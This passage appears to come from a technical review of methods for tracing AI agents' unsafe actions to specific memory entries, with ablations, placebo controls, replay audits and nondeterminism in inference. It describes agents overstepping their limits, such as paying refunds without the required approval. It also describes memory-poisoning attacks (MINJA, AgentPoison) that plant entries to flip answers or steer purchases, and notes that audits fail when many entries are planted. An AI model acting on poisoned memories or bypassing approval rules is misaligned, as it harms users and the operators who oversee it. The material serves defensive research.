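The share rose in all 21 comparisons. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, even though the comparisons aren't independent, since the models faced the same tasks. Some of the individual rises could be chance, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from 17 harmful browsing tasks to 23.

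Zhao and colleagues also had three annotators examine cases in which the retrieved experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most often, the experience supplied a procedure that the agent followed when it should have refused. But in the household tests, 18% to 39% of each model's cases occurred because the experience corrected the format of the agent's output. Without it, the agent had failed for technical reasons, and the benchmark had counted the failure as safe. Deleting the memory in those cases would restore the good score only because the agent would fail for technical reasons again.

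Most of the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers models available by January 2026, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and still finds that agents pick up unsafe shortcuts from memory at "non-negligible levels". It also reports that agents taking part in Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, may not have become less safe, so outside material may not always have this effect.

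### Is it the content, or just more text?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a longer prompt alone had made their agents less safe. They removed the retrieved experience and lengthened the agents' instructions until the prompt was as long as before. In the browsing tests, length explained little of the effect. Across five models, the retrieved experience had raised the share of harmful tasks that the agents completed by 5 to 16 percentage points, while the longer instructions raised it by 0 to 3.

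However, the added text, which GPT-4o wrote, included further clarifications and constraints that might make an agent more careful. In the household tests, two models did fewer harmful tasks with the longer instructions than with the original ones, which is consistent with the additions having some protective effect. The text was also among the instructions, where a model may treat it differently from a retrieved memory. A better control would put irrelevant memories in the slot used for retrieved memories.

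*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used a control of this kind. The study examined whether a user's personal habits affect the settings an agent chooses when it calls a tool for unrelated professional work. In one scenario, the memories describe someone who skims novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue. The agent should choose "comprehensive" validation, but the memories may lead it to choose "quick".

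Each of the 105 scenarios comes with five or six biased memories and an equal set of neutral ones, which have the same structure, length and level of detail but express no relevant preference. Dabas and colleagues ran every scenario five times with no memories, with the neutral set and with the biased set. For each set they calculated

r = critical settings that switched to a worse value ÷ all critical settings,

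counting a switch only if the agent had chosen properly without memories. They then took the difference between the two rates as the drift. The subtraction removes whatever effect any personal memory would have had.

Across eight models, r was between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories and between 0.38 and 0.83 with biased ones. This is the clearest evidence in the work covered here that a memory's content changes what an agent does, beyond any effect of having a memory at all. The evidence is weaker on the size of the effect, because an automated procedure rewrote each scenario up to four times to get as much drift as possible out of GPT-5.2. Dabas and colleagues describe the result as a worst case that does not show how often drift happens in ordinary use.

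That procedure had access to the tool's settings when it wrote the memories, so some memories share words with the settings. To check whether the shared words were responsible, Dabas and colleagues gave each scenario the biased memories from a different scenario with the same kind of bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its original drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%. So a memory doesn't have to resemble the task to affect it, but for GPT-5.4 more than half the effect depended on the match.

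Some replacement histories can't serve as placebos. *The Memory Curse* (2026) used the invented record of cooperation described in the previous section, which raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. In a repeated game, the record is a player's evidence about its partner, and a sensible human would usually cooperate too with a partner who had cooperated for 80 rounds. The result shows that the model's behaviour depended on what the record contained. To find out whether the old record had been suppressing cooperation, the experimenters would need to compare it with a record of the same length that gives no information about either player's choices.

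### When removing the memory removes something else

A no-memory condition often differs from the memory condition in more than the memory. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, gave agents stores that mixed correct entries with misleading ones, such as repeated reports that coffee cures headaches. Each case has three rounds, with a related question in each, and the software adds the agent's answer to the store before the next round. For the ablation, Xie and colleagues removed the store and asked the three questions independently. These are the rates of unsafe answers, in per cent, on 108 requests for advice:

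| Model | Store | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Removed | 50.5 | 71.7 | 66.7 |
| | Present | 85.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Removed | 42.6 | 61.1 | 64.8 |
| | Present | 84.2 | 80.5 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Removed | 27.3 | 32.3 | 21.2 |
| | Present | 67.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

In rounds 2 and 3, the ablated agent lacked both the misleading entries and its own earlier answers, so the comparison can't separate their effects. In round 1, when there were no earlier answers, the memory store raised the rate by 35 to 42 points. This is good evidence that the store mattered, although the comparison had no placebo.

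In the rows without a store, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe answers to 50.5% of the first questions and 71.7% of the second. Nothing could carry over between them, so the later questions must be harder for this model. Someone who looked only at runs with a store might attribute such a rise to the memory gradually getting worse.

That mistake would be easy to make with the benchmark's 83 tool-using tasks. With the store, Qwen3-32B acted unsafely in 77.1%, 86.9% and 89.2% of cases over the three rounds. Without it, the figures were 78.3%, 83.1% and 89.2%. The rate rose about as much without the store, so memory does not explain the rise, and clearing the store would not have helped. With a different memory system, A-MEM, the rates were 60.2%, 71.1% and 72.3%, lower than with no memory, so deleting that store would have made the agent less safe. Xie and colleagues conclude from their control runs that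 the memory causes the unsafe behaviour, not gaps in the model's knowledge. The results on the advice questions support this, but those on the tool-using tasks do not.

A better test of accumulation in the same study varies only the feedback and keeps the questions and the store the same. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution, and the software saved these reactions with the answers. The published rates for the nine models on the advice questions average 76.2% in round 1 both with and without feedback, as expected before any feedback has arrived. By round 3, the average is 75.2% without feedback and 85.5% with it. The 10-point gap therefore comes from the feedback and from whatever it changed in the agent's stored answers.

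### Removing part of the memory

Few operators outside an experiment will want to wipe an agent's entire memory, since it also holds things the agent needs. The more practical question is how much behaviour changes when they delete only part of it, and the existing results are mixed.

Zhao and colleagues varied how many stored experiences the agent retrieved for each task. GPT-4o became less safe on web tasks as the number rose, and household agents that retrieved seven or nine entries did worse than those that retrieved one or three. This suggests that deleting each memory would help a little. Dabas and colleagues varied the share of biased entries among an agent's memories from none to all, and found that even a small share could produce nearly the full drift, so deleting most of the biased entries would change almost nothing. The results may differ because Zhao and colleagues used memories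 from ordinary, harmless work, each with a weak effect, while Dabas and colleagues chose memories for their strong effects. An operator won't know in advance which kind of memory an agent has stored.

One can also leave the memory in place and try to weaken its influence. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and to decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In their 40 cases, the same reminder reduced unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%. When Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories, it still switched 33% of the critical settings to worse values, down from 50% without the instruction but well above the 7% with neutral memories. An agent given such a reminder is therefore a poor substitute for an agent without the memory.

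Intervening inside the model worked better. Dabas and colleagues recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B under explicit orders to be, for example, impatient, and under orders to be the opposite. The difference between the two recordings gave them a direction in the model's activity. Just before the model chose a setting, with the biased memories still in its context, they pushed its activity the other way. This restored the correct value in 49 of 66 scenarios. The method needs access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

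Automatic filters have the opposite problem of removing too much. A small model that screened memories for relevance caught every biased memory in the benchmark, where personal life and professional task are cleanly separate. On 50 harder cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, it let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones and kept only 61.0% of the memories the agent needed.

### Restoring the self-description but keeping the notes

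Tallam gave an agent using GPT-4.1 mini a self-description that told it to be careful and open about uncertainty, then replaced it with one that called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. In some conditions, the agent then interacted with a series of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose which of these interactions to store. In the last condition, Tallam restored the careful description but left the stored memories in place.

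Every version of the agent then responded to five ambiguous tasks, such as deciding whether to approve a vendor contract or roll out a security patch on incomplete data. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style and how well they matched the description the agent had at the time.

| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Fit with description |
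|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Decisive | Kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Careful | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit had raised the style score by 5 points, from 2.0 to 7.0. After the reversal it was still 3.4 points above the control, so the share of the shift that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

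A reviewer who compared the agent's description with the original would have found no difference, but two-thirds of the change in behaviour remained. On the other scores, by the same formula, 65% of the increased preference for immediate action and 94% of the loss in thoroughness remained.

The 0.68 figure is not the memory's share of the responsibility, because the memory's measured effect depends on the order in which the changes are removed. The four conditions cover every combination of the two descriptions with and without memory, so both orders can be compared. In the agent with both changes, deleting the memory alone leaves the score at 7.0, so by that test the memory has no effect. Restoring the description alone lowers the score by 1.6 points, and undoing both changes lowers it by 5. Either change can sustain the decisive style without the other, so removing one at a time greatly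 understates their combined effect. The judge may also have treated 7 as a practical maximum, which would hide any extra effect of the memory. A later section covers how to divide credit in such cases.

The memories' effect may have come from the users rather than the edit. Tallam interprets the result as the edit persisting through the memories that formed under it. But those memories came from users who wanted fast, confident answers. Given the same users, an agent that kept its careful description throughout might have stored the same preferences and also scored 5.4. In that case, the users would be the whole cause and the edit would have had no lasting effect. Separating the two would take a fifth condition, in which the careful agent goes through the same training interactions.

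The experiment is also small. Tallam calls it a narrow proof of concept, and each average appears to come from five whole-number scores, one per task.

### A larger pilot, and why it can't settle the matter

Tallam repeated the four conditions on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and three random seeds, for a total of 240 responses. This time Tallam measured the edit distance and embedding distance between each response and the control response to the same task, rather than having a model judge the responses. Edit distance is the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Embedding distance compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning.

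The share that remained was now the distance in the reverted condition divided by the distance in the condition with both the edit and the memory. By embedding distance it was 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and by edit distance 0.92 and 0.95. Before the run, Tallam had decided to go ahead with a larger study if the lower end of the confidence interval was above 0.30 in both models, and it easily was. The underlying figures are less impressive:

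| Model | Condition | Edit distance | Embedding distance | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Control | 0 | 0 | 1,580 |
| | Edit only | 0.774 | 0.153 | 508 |
| | Edit and memory | 0.829 | 0.196 | 318 |
| | Reverted | 0.759 | 0.149 | 575 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Control | 0 | 0 | 1,726 |
| | Edit only | 0.732 | 0.130 | 1,530 |
| | Edit and memory | 0.754 | 0.184 | 818 |
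| | Reverted | 0.717 | 0.145 | 1,143 |

The last column shows how response length confounds edit distance. Turning a response of 575 characters into one of 1,580 takes at least 1,005 insertions, so the difference in length alone gives an edit distance of about 0.64. Most of the 0.759 for GPT-4o mini could therefore come from shorter answers. Tallam accepts this and gives more weight to embedding distance, which does not depend directly on length but may depend on it indirectly, since an answer a third as long usually leaves things out.

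The pilot's two distances measure how far a response is from the control, but not how it differs. A reverted response can be as far from the control as an edited one without resembling the edited one. In the first experiment, by contrast, a score of 5.4 meant that the answers were still decisive in style.

A more serious problem is that the memories can't have recorded anything about the period when the decisive description was in use. To avoid steering the answers, Tallam used a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers, which were written in advance, unrelated to the tasks, and not produced by any model. The reverted agent is therefore the original agent with 50 irrelevant items in its context, which is close to a placebo history. Those items moved its responses about as far from the control as rewriting the self-description did (0.149 against 0.153 for one model, 0.145 against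 0.130 for the other). Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't distinguish a lasting trace of the edit from a general sensitivity to whatever is in the context.

By contrast, Dabas and colleagues found that neutral memories had little effect, but they measured whether a particular wrong setting occurred. Almost any added text will change the wording of an answer, so for the shop, how often the agent pays without asking is a much better measure than how much its replies change.

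Tallam says the missing condition is one that restores the careful description and also clears the memory. By the argument at the start of this section, an agent in that condition receives the same text as the control, so its distance will be zero or close to it. The planned study of 2,700 responses includes this condition and divides the reverted agent's distance by the cleared agent's distance. Because the divisor is near zero, the ratio will be large for almost any memory, including an irrelevant one, so it won't identify a trace of the edit either. The study also has a more useful comparison, a condition with inert filler of the same length as the memories. If real memories move the agent no further than filler does, their content isn't responsible for the movement.

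## Can the change be traced to one memory or note?

Emptying the memory store shows the shop only that some note mattered. To find which one, it can remove the notes one at a time, repeat the $640 request many times after each removal, and see which removals make the agent go back to asking. This gives each note's leave-one-out effect, the change in outcome from removing one input and keeping all the others. The effect is easy to calculate, but removing a note cleanly is hard because the software selects again what to fetch after each deletion, and the agent may have copied the note's content into other notes.

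### When another note takes its place

Most memory software ranks stored entries by how well they match the current request and puts the top few into the context. Suppose the shop's software fetches two notes per request, and for session 41 it ranks the lesson first, the complaint second and the summary third. If the shop deletes the lesson from the store, the summary moves up, and the agent reads about a $720 refund paid directly to a pleased customer. If the shop instead cuts the lesson out of the text already fetched, nothing replaces it. With invented numbers:

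| What the shop does | Notes the agent reads | Runs that pay without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lesson, complaint | 90% |
| Cuts the lesson from the context | Complaint | 30% |
| Deletes the lesson from the store | Complaint, summary | 75% |

The lesson's effect is 60 points by one test and 15 by the other. The first figure measures how much the lesson's text affected this decision, while the second is the effect to expect if a technician deletes the lesson and another note takes its place. The first section gave figures for the case where nothing replaces the lesson. Deletion could also appear to have a larger effect if the next note in the ranking happened to mention the approval rule. So the shop needs a log of the fetched notes for every re-run, not only for the original session.

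### When the content survives elsewhere

Deleting the supervisor's remark leaves the lesson derived from it in the store, as the first section showed. Agents often write derived text like this. In the usual arrangement, called compaction, the software prompts the model to summarise its progress when the history fills about 90% to 95% of the context window, then starts a fresh context from that summary (*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026). Deployed agents build each new summary on the previous one (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). The remark could therefore reach session 41 after several rewrites, in words that a search for the original would miss.

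Deleting the source can also make a mistaken note harder to correct. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) compares agents that have only a note with missing details to agents that also get the source back. When asked "are you sure?", the agents with the source worked out the answer again, while the others repeated the wrong value or declined to answer. In the shop's case, the supervisor had written only about "ones like this". If the shop deletes that remark and keeps the lesson, the agent can no longer tell that the lesson is broader than the remark.

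### MemAudit: removing one entry and running the agent again

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies leave-one-out removal to memories that an attacker has planted. The attacker has no access to the memory store and plants entries by talking to the agent, a method called MINJA. In the question-answering task, the planted entries teach the agent a rule for changing the answer letter whenever a question contains the word "food". In the shopping task, they steer anyone looking for a toothbrush towards one product.

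The audit starts from harmful events that have already happened. For each memory m that the agent had in its context at the time, MemAudit removes m, runs the agent again on the same request, and computes

score(m) = h(y) − h(y without m),

where y is the recorded output and h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. It then adds up each memory's scores over all the events. In the shopping task, the software repeats its search after every removal, so another entry can move up. In the question-answering task, the log lists the fetched entries, and the auditor can remove one inside the recorded context. The same score can therefore measure two different effects.

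The baseline also has the selection problem described earlier, since h(y) is always 1. If the unedited agent would repeat the harm in only 80% of re-runs, a memory with no influence would still score 0.2 on average. The published procedure makes only one re-run per memory and event, so such a memory can rank near the top by chance. Summing over many events reduces this error, and a later section covers how many runs are enough.

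MemAudit's other signal comes from the text of the memory store alone, without running the agent. A small language model estimates whether the entries in each similar pair contradict each other, and an entry scores highly if it contradicts many of the entries similar to it. For example, a rule that changes the answers to food questions will contradict ordinary entries about food. The final ranking weights the causal score at 0.6 and the contradiction score at 0.4, and the auditor deletes the top-ranked entries.

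These are the rates at which the attack succeeded against GPT-4o, with planted entries making up 20% of the store in question answering and 15% in shopping:

| Entries deleted | Question answering | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Chosen at random | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| Those fetched most often | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| Ranked by causal score alone | 32.0% | 48.3% |
| Ranked by contradiction alone | 46.0% | 47.2% |
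| Ranked by both | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Random deletion didn't help, so the ranking carries some information about which entries to delete. But the perfect result depends on giving the causal score a weight of 0.6. At 0.4, 34% of attacks on question answering still succeeded, and at 0.8, 29% did. Tan and colleagues report these comparisons on the same tasks as the main result, so 0.6 may look better than it would on a new attack. For another model, DeepSeek, they also give two different rates at the same density of planted entries, 10% in one table and 0% in another.

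The audit often fails when many entries are planted. In question answering with GPT-4o, the attack still succeeded after the audit 60% of the time when 25% of the store's entries were planted, and 90% of the time when 50% were. In shopping, the attack's success rate after the audit rose from zero with 15% planted entries to 86.7% with 24%.

Suppose the agent fetches five entries and three of them teach the same false rule. Removing any one leaves two that still teach it, and a repeated search may bring in another. Each entry's causal score is then close to zero, although the three together are the whole cause. (Shapley values, which a later section explains, are meant for such cases.) The contradiction score weakens too, because each planted entry now has neighbours that match it. Tan and colleagues suggest rolling back or cleaning the whole store in this case.

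### DriftGuard: rewriting one entry and predicting the result

Pan and colleagues rewrite the suspect memory instead of deleting it, as the first section described. This leaves no gap for the software to fill with another note. DriftGuard restores the agent's state just before an action and runs it to the end of the task, once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one. Both runs start from the same model, tool state, environment and random seed. Software then records whether each of four things happened:

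- the agent's next action changed, in its choice of tool, its settings or the order of its calls;
- an attack that had succeeded now failed;
- a violation of policy disappeared;
- a task that had failed now succeeded.

Pan and colleagues repeat each pair three times and take a majority vote on each item. The last three items count only improvements, but the first counts any change of action, including one due to chance. Using the same seed doesn't prevent this, because even a small change of wording can change the model's choices. If a harmless paraphrase changed the next action in 30% of pairs, three repeats would still produce a majority for a change about 22% of the time. Running such paraphrases as placebos would measure how often this happens.

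Replaying an agent with four fetched memories takes four extra runs for every action, which is too slow while a customer is waiting. Pan and colleagues therefore use the replays only to produce training data for a 7-billion-parameter model, which predicts the four results from the text available to the agent before it acts. In daily use, DriftGuard scores text with this model and does not re-run the agent.

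The tests use average precision to measure how well this model picks out the memories that changed something in the replays. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores the fraction of fetched memories that changed something. The results below are with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent.

| Benchmark | Random ranking | Best language-model judge | DriftGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
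| AgentPoison | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| MPBench | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The best judge was Claude Opus 5, which saw a few examples but was not trained on the replays. DriftGuard clearly beats it, though neither seems accurate enough to rely on for MPBench. Of 1,000 memories fetched there, about 41 changed something in the replays. When set to wrongly flag 10% of the harmless memories, DriftGuard catches about 23 of the 41 and raises about 96 false alarms.

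The predictions got much worse without the record of what the agent had done so far. On AgentPoison, the score fell from 0.61 to 0.47 when the experimenters removed that record, and to 0.39 when they shuffled it. This fits the idea that a note can be harmless in one task and decisive in another. If so, a list of "bad notes" that omits the situation would be of limited use.

### Rescoring the recorded action

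An investigator with access to the model's probabilities can test single sentences without running the agent at all. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, start by showing the model the recorded session one step at a time and computing how probable the recorded action is after each step. A step that makes the action much more probable gets a high score. Within such a step, they score each sentence s by adding two quantities:

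Drop(s) = log p(action | context) − log p(action | context without s)

Hold(s) = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | context)

Drop is large if removing the sentence makes the action much less likely, and Hold is large if the sentence is nearly enough to produce the action on its own. If cutting one sentence lowers the probability of paying from 0.9 to 0.3, Drop is log 3, or about 1.1. A fall from 0.009 to 0.003 gives the same score, so Drop can rank sentences but doesn't measure how often the agent would behave differently.

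This method has no sampling noise, because the model computes the probability of a fixed text. But that text is only one wording of the action. If removing the sentence would change how the agent phrases its reply but not whether it pays, the method still counts the change as an effect. The scores for whole steps also depend on the order of the steps. If the remark and the lesson would each be enough to make the agent pay, the one earlier in the record gets most of the credit.

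Qian and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to advise a family to be frugal. A user ignored its advice, bought an expensive gaming laptop, and later reported having earned back $800 with it. The agent then recommended a $1,000 chair. The sentence about the $800 got the highest score, and it plausibly explains the recommendation.

The researchers tested the method on nine sessions with Llama-3.1-70B, eight of which they had designed. 94% of the time, the sentence it ranked highest was one that all five human annotators had marked as a likely cause. A simpler score based only on removal reached 83%. But annotators choose sentences that look like causes, so a method can agree with them without finding what influenced the model. Deleting the top-ranked sentence and letting the agent choose again would be a better test.

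### Tracing an error through memory operations

Sometimes a faulty memory entry results from how the software or the agent handled the information. In the refund example, the agent turned the supervisor's limited remark into a general rule when it wrote the lesson. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adds code to memory systems to record every operation, such as extracting a fact from a message, updating an entry or fetching it, along with the input and output text. These records form a graph that an investigator can use to follow a piece of information from the first message to the final answer. The shop could use such a graph to find every note derived from the remark, then delete them together.

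MemTrace searches for the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have led to the right answer, assuming every later step had then succeeded. A language model starts from the messages most relevant to the question and the correct answer, then follows the graph forwards until it finds an operation that lost or distorted information. MemTrace doesn't make the correction and re-run the agent, because repeating months of memory operations would take too many resources and a later step might fail anyway. It works only from records and doesn't compute the probability of the agent's actions.

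MemTrace has the most realistic test set in this section, with 160 failures that arose in four memory systems without anyone planting an error. With GPT-5.4, MemTrace identified the faulty operation in 38% of them. A version that searches the operations by keyword instead of following the graph reached 46%, and a judge given the log as plain text reached 19%. The correct answers came from human annotators, not re-runs.

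Deng and colleagues also tested MemTrace with an intervention. They used its findings to rewrite the prompts behind the operations it had identified as faulty in Mem0, a widely used memory system, and ran Mem0 again. Its score on questions about long conversations rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Rewriting prompts without those findings lowered it to 44.7%. MemTrace's attributions were therefore right often enough to be useful, although the test can't confirm any single one.

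### The label on a claim

A note's effect can depend on the label for its source and the instructions on how to use it. In the source-label experiment mentioned earlier, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026, *The Self-Correction Illusion*) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In the other conditions, they also added an identical copy of the claim, labelled as a user's message, a tool's reply or a stored memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and subject on 30 tasks each, using only tasks in which the model had let the error pass when not asked to check.

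In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of these labels made the model significantly more likely to point out the error. Qwen2.5-72B flagged the arithmetic error in 17% of cases without the copy and in 70% with the copy labelled as memory. A second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points, so repetition doesn't explain the result. Setting the claim apart with neutral markers raised the rate to 40%, so the label itself accounts for the remaining 30 points.

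These figures count only the corrections that the models stated explicitly. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, and the accuracy of their final answers barely changed. An investigator who measured only what the agent wrote about a note would therefore overestimate how much the label affected its decisions. Reasoning models had less room to improve, and in a small check DeepSeek-R1 caught every error under every label.

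Chen and colleagues then measured how often a wrong claim ended up in Qwen's final answer on arithmetic tasks it had originally solved. This happened in 83% of cases when the claim was in the model's own reasoning, but in 3% when it was in a stored memory, the same rate as with no false claim. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true and not to verify it raised the 3% to 70%.

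If the shop's instructions tell the agent to trust its stored lessons, deleting either the lesson or that instruction might be enough to make the agent request approval again. A test that only removes notes, one at a time, would attribute the whole change to the lesson.

### A summary in place of the history

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, tested what happens when an agent's own summary replaces its recent history. Their agent, built on MiniMax-M3, used simulated apps in the AppWorld benchmark. At 590 points where the software had made this replacement, they restored the apps' state and reran the agent for up to five actions. They did this several times with the recent history intact and several times with the summary, for 4,640 runs in all.

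At the first action, the runs with the summary had about 11 more failed actions per 100 than the runs with the history. They also repeated more of their earlier calls, especially from the second action on. Lost facts don't obviously explain this, because the agent could use the apps to look up almost anything it had seen before.

In a separate test, Min and colleagues kept the recorded steps fixed and sampled only the agent's next action, without carrying it out. They compared the actions under each version of the context with those under the full history, using

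distance = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where p(a) and q(a) are the shares of samples in which the agent chose action a. A distance of 0 means identical behaviour and 1 means no overlap. After a correction for sampling noise, the distance was 0.149 when the agent had an older summary plus the recent steps word for word, 0.233 when a new summary had absorbed those steps, and 0.289 when they were missing altogether. By this rough measure, the summary kept about 40% of the influence that the recent steps had when the agent could read them in full.

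Min and colleagues don't claim to know why the rest was lost. The summary may leave something out, describe the progress wrongly, or contain everything in a form the agent uses badly. In the last case, no single sentence would be the cause, so removing sentences one by one would not explain the loss. Harmful summaries are also hard to predict. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) used the same replays to try to predict them from the agent's earlier behaviour, and found only a modest effect.

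### Notes that nobody planted

Tan et al. and Pan et al. re-ran agents, but they tested detection on memory stores that contained planted entries. Deng et al. studied errors that arose on their own, but relied on human judgement to locate the fault. So there is little direct evidence on how well replay finds an ordinary note that has misled an agent, and there are reasons to expect it to do worse on such notes than on planted ones.

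A planted entry has to change the agent's behaviour to be useful to the attacker, and it often conflicts with the other stored entries. An ordinary note can mislead even when it is accurate. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, give the example of a driving system that has to drive in Britain using memories from the United States. Their method for detecting such cases keeps the memories fixed, changes the request, and compares the model's internal activity before it answers. It separated misleading from sound memories fairly well, but it tests the retrieved memories as a group and doesn't identify which one is at fault.

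Simulated mistakes may also be a poor substitute for real ones. To simulate an agent's note-taking mistake, *MemDoctor* (2026) has a language model choose a plausible wrong answer and change every place in the selected records that states or implies the right one. A real agent is more likely to get one note wrong and leave the right answer in another, which can hide the wrong note's effect.

DriftGuard's rewriting step would have trouble with the summary from session 31, which records a $720 refund and a pleased customer but contains no harmful instruction to remove. If the rewritten version records the same facts, the replay will show no effect, even if the agent is treating the refund as a precedent. Deleting the note would be a better test, as long as the shop checks what the software retrieves in its place.

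MemAudit's contradiction score would probably miss the lesson, since the remark and the summary both agree with it. Its causal score could still work, because the shop can state exactly which outcome it objects to and the calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the note. But the complaint, the remark, the lesson and the summary all push the agent towards paying quickly, so the agent's memory resembles the memory stores with many planted entries, where removing one entry changed very little.

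## How do randomness and hidden state limit a replay?

When the shop removes a note and repeats session 41, the new run may differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the note. The model may pick different words, a tool may time out, or the restored copy may lack something the original had. To attribute a difference to the edit, the shop needs to know how much the runs would have differed without the edit.

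### Where the variation comes from

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) classifies variation in an agent's behaviour by the layer where it enters. The table adapts this classification and adds state missing from the snapshot.

| Source | In session 41 | What can hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tokens (words or parts of words) | The model writes a call to the refund tool instead of a question to the supervisor | The same random numbers, if the text and the probabilities are also the same |
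| Numerical differences on the server | Two nearly tied tokens swap places | Control over the hardware, the software and the grouping of requests |
| Tools and environment | The ticket system times out or lists a new refund | Recorded replies, or a working copy of the system |
| State missing from the snapshot | The copy resumes with different random numbers or an expired login | A more complete snapshot |

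Sampling is random only in a limited sense, because the random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm. The algorithm's starting value, called the seed, determines every number it produces. To choose a token, the software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible next token, with lengths equal to the probabilities the model gives them. It then takes the next random number and picks the token whose segment contains it. Two copies with the same text, the same probabilities and the same position in the same stream of random numbers will therefore write the same tokens.

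### Why temperature zero is not enough

Developers often try to remove sampling by setting the temperature to zero. If z_i is the model's raw score for token i, its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T).

In an example by Hydari and Iqbal with four possible actions, the top-scoring action has a probability of 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.87 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the top-scoring action.

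A model's output can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at that setting with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the batch size affects how its low-level routines, called kernels, split up their sums. An agent's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in those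 scores can change which one is chosen, and everything the agent generates afterward builds on different text.

Even where temperature zero works, a replay at that setting may miss a lesson's effect on the deployed agent. Suppose the deployed agent samples at T = 1 and one token decides whether it pays. If the lesson raises the probability of paying from 55% to 95%, an agent at temperature zero will pay every time with or without the lesson, so the replay will show no effect. Shah also notes that some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting.

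### What controlled serving can fix

A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers in the Feynman test were identical. These kernels are slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one improvement.

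*LLM-42* (2026) reports that a server's throughput fell by 56% when a single request in the batch had to be processed deterministically, because every other request then had to use the slower kernels too. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps most of the fast kernels and pads batches to a constant shape. This relies on most of the fast kernels giving a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape.

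An investigator who controls the server can also send one request at a time. Shah observed that a local model used this way with a fixed seed replayed exactly. However, *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that requests sent singly and in order could still diverge because of prefix caching. A server with this feature stores its intermediate results for the opening of a text and reuses them when another request begins the same way. The model then processes the remaining tokens in a different grouping, which changes the rounding. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names prefix caching and batching as reasons why its serving software's output varied at temperature zero.

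This problem especially affects replays, because they repeat long openings. An unedited re-run can take most of its text from the cache, while an edited one can't reuse anything after the edit. The shop should turn the cache off or use an implementation that gives the same results with and without it.

Numerical differences can also shift rates. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. The edited and unedited runs should therefore use the same software and hardware. If the original session ran on an ordinary shared server, deterministic re-runs may match one another exactly but still not reproduce it.

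### Identical snapshots that behaved differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found the same kind of false agreement when they replaced the language model with a fixed program that knew the right answers. They ran the program on AgentCE-Bench, a set of simulated tool-using tasks, and wrote their own snapshot software because the benchmark has none. The tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time, and the program retried after each failure, making up to ten attempts per item.

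With tool failures switched off, the snapshots appeared to restore correctly. The experimenters restored five copies of each snapshot and compared their hashes, which are short codes computed from the contents. The copies' hashes matched for all 108 distinct states. When the experimenters deliberately changed a single field, the hash changed in all 45 tests.

They then switched the failures on and took snapshots at 24 points, covering six task domains, two task sizes and two positions in the run. The table shows how many of the 24 continuations differed.

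| Comparison | 5% failures | 20% failures |
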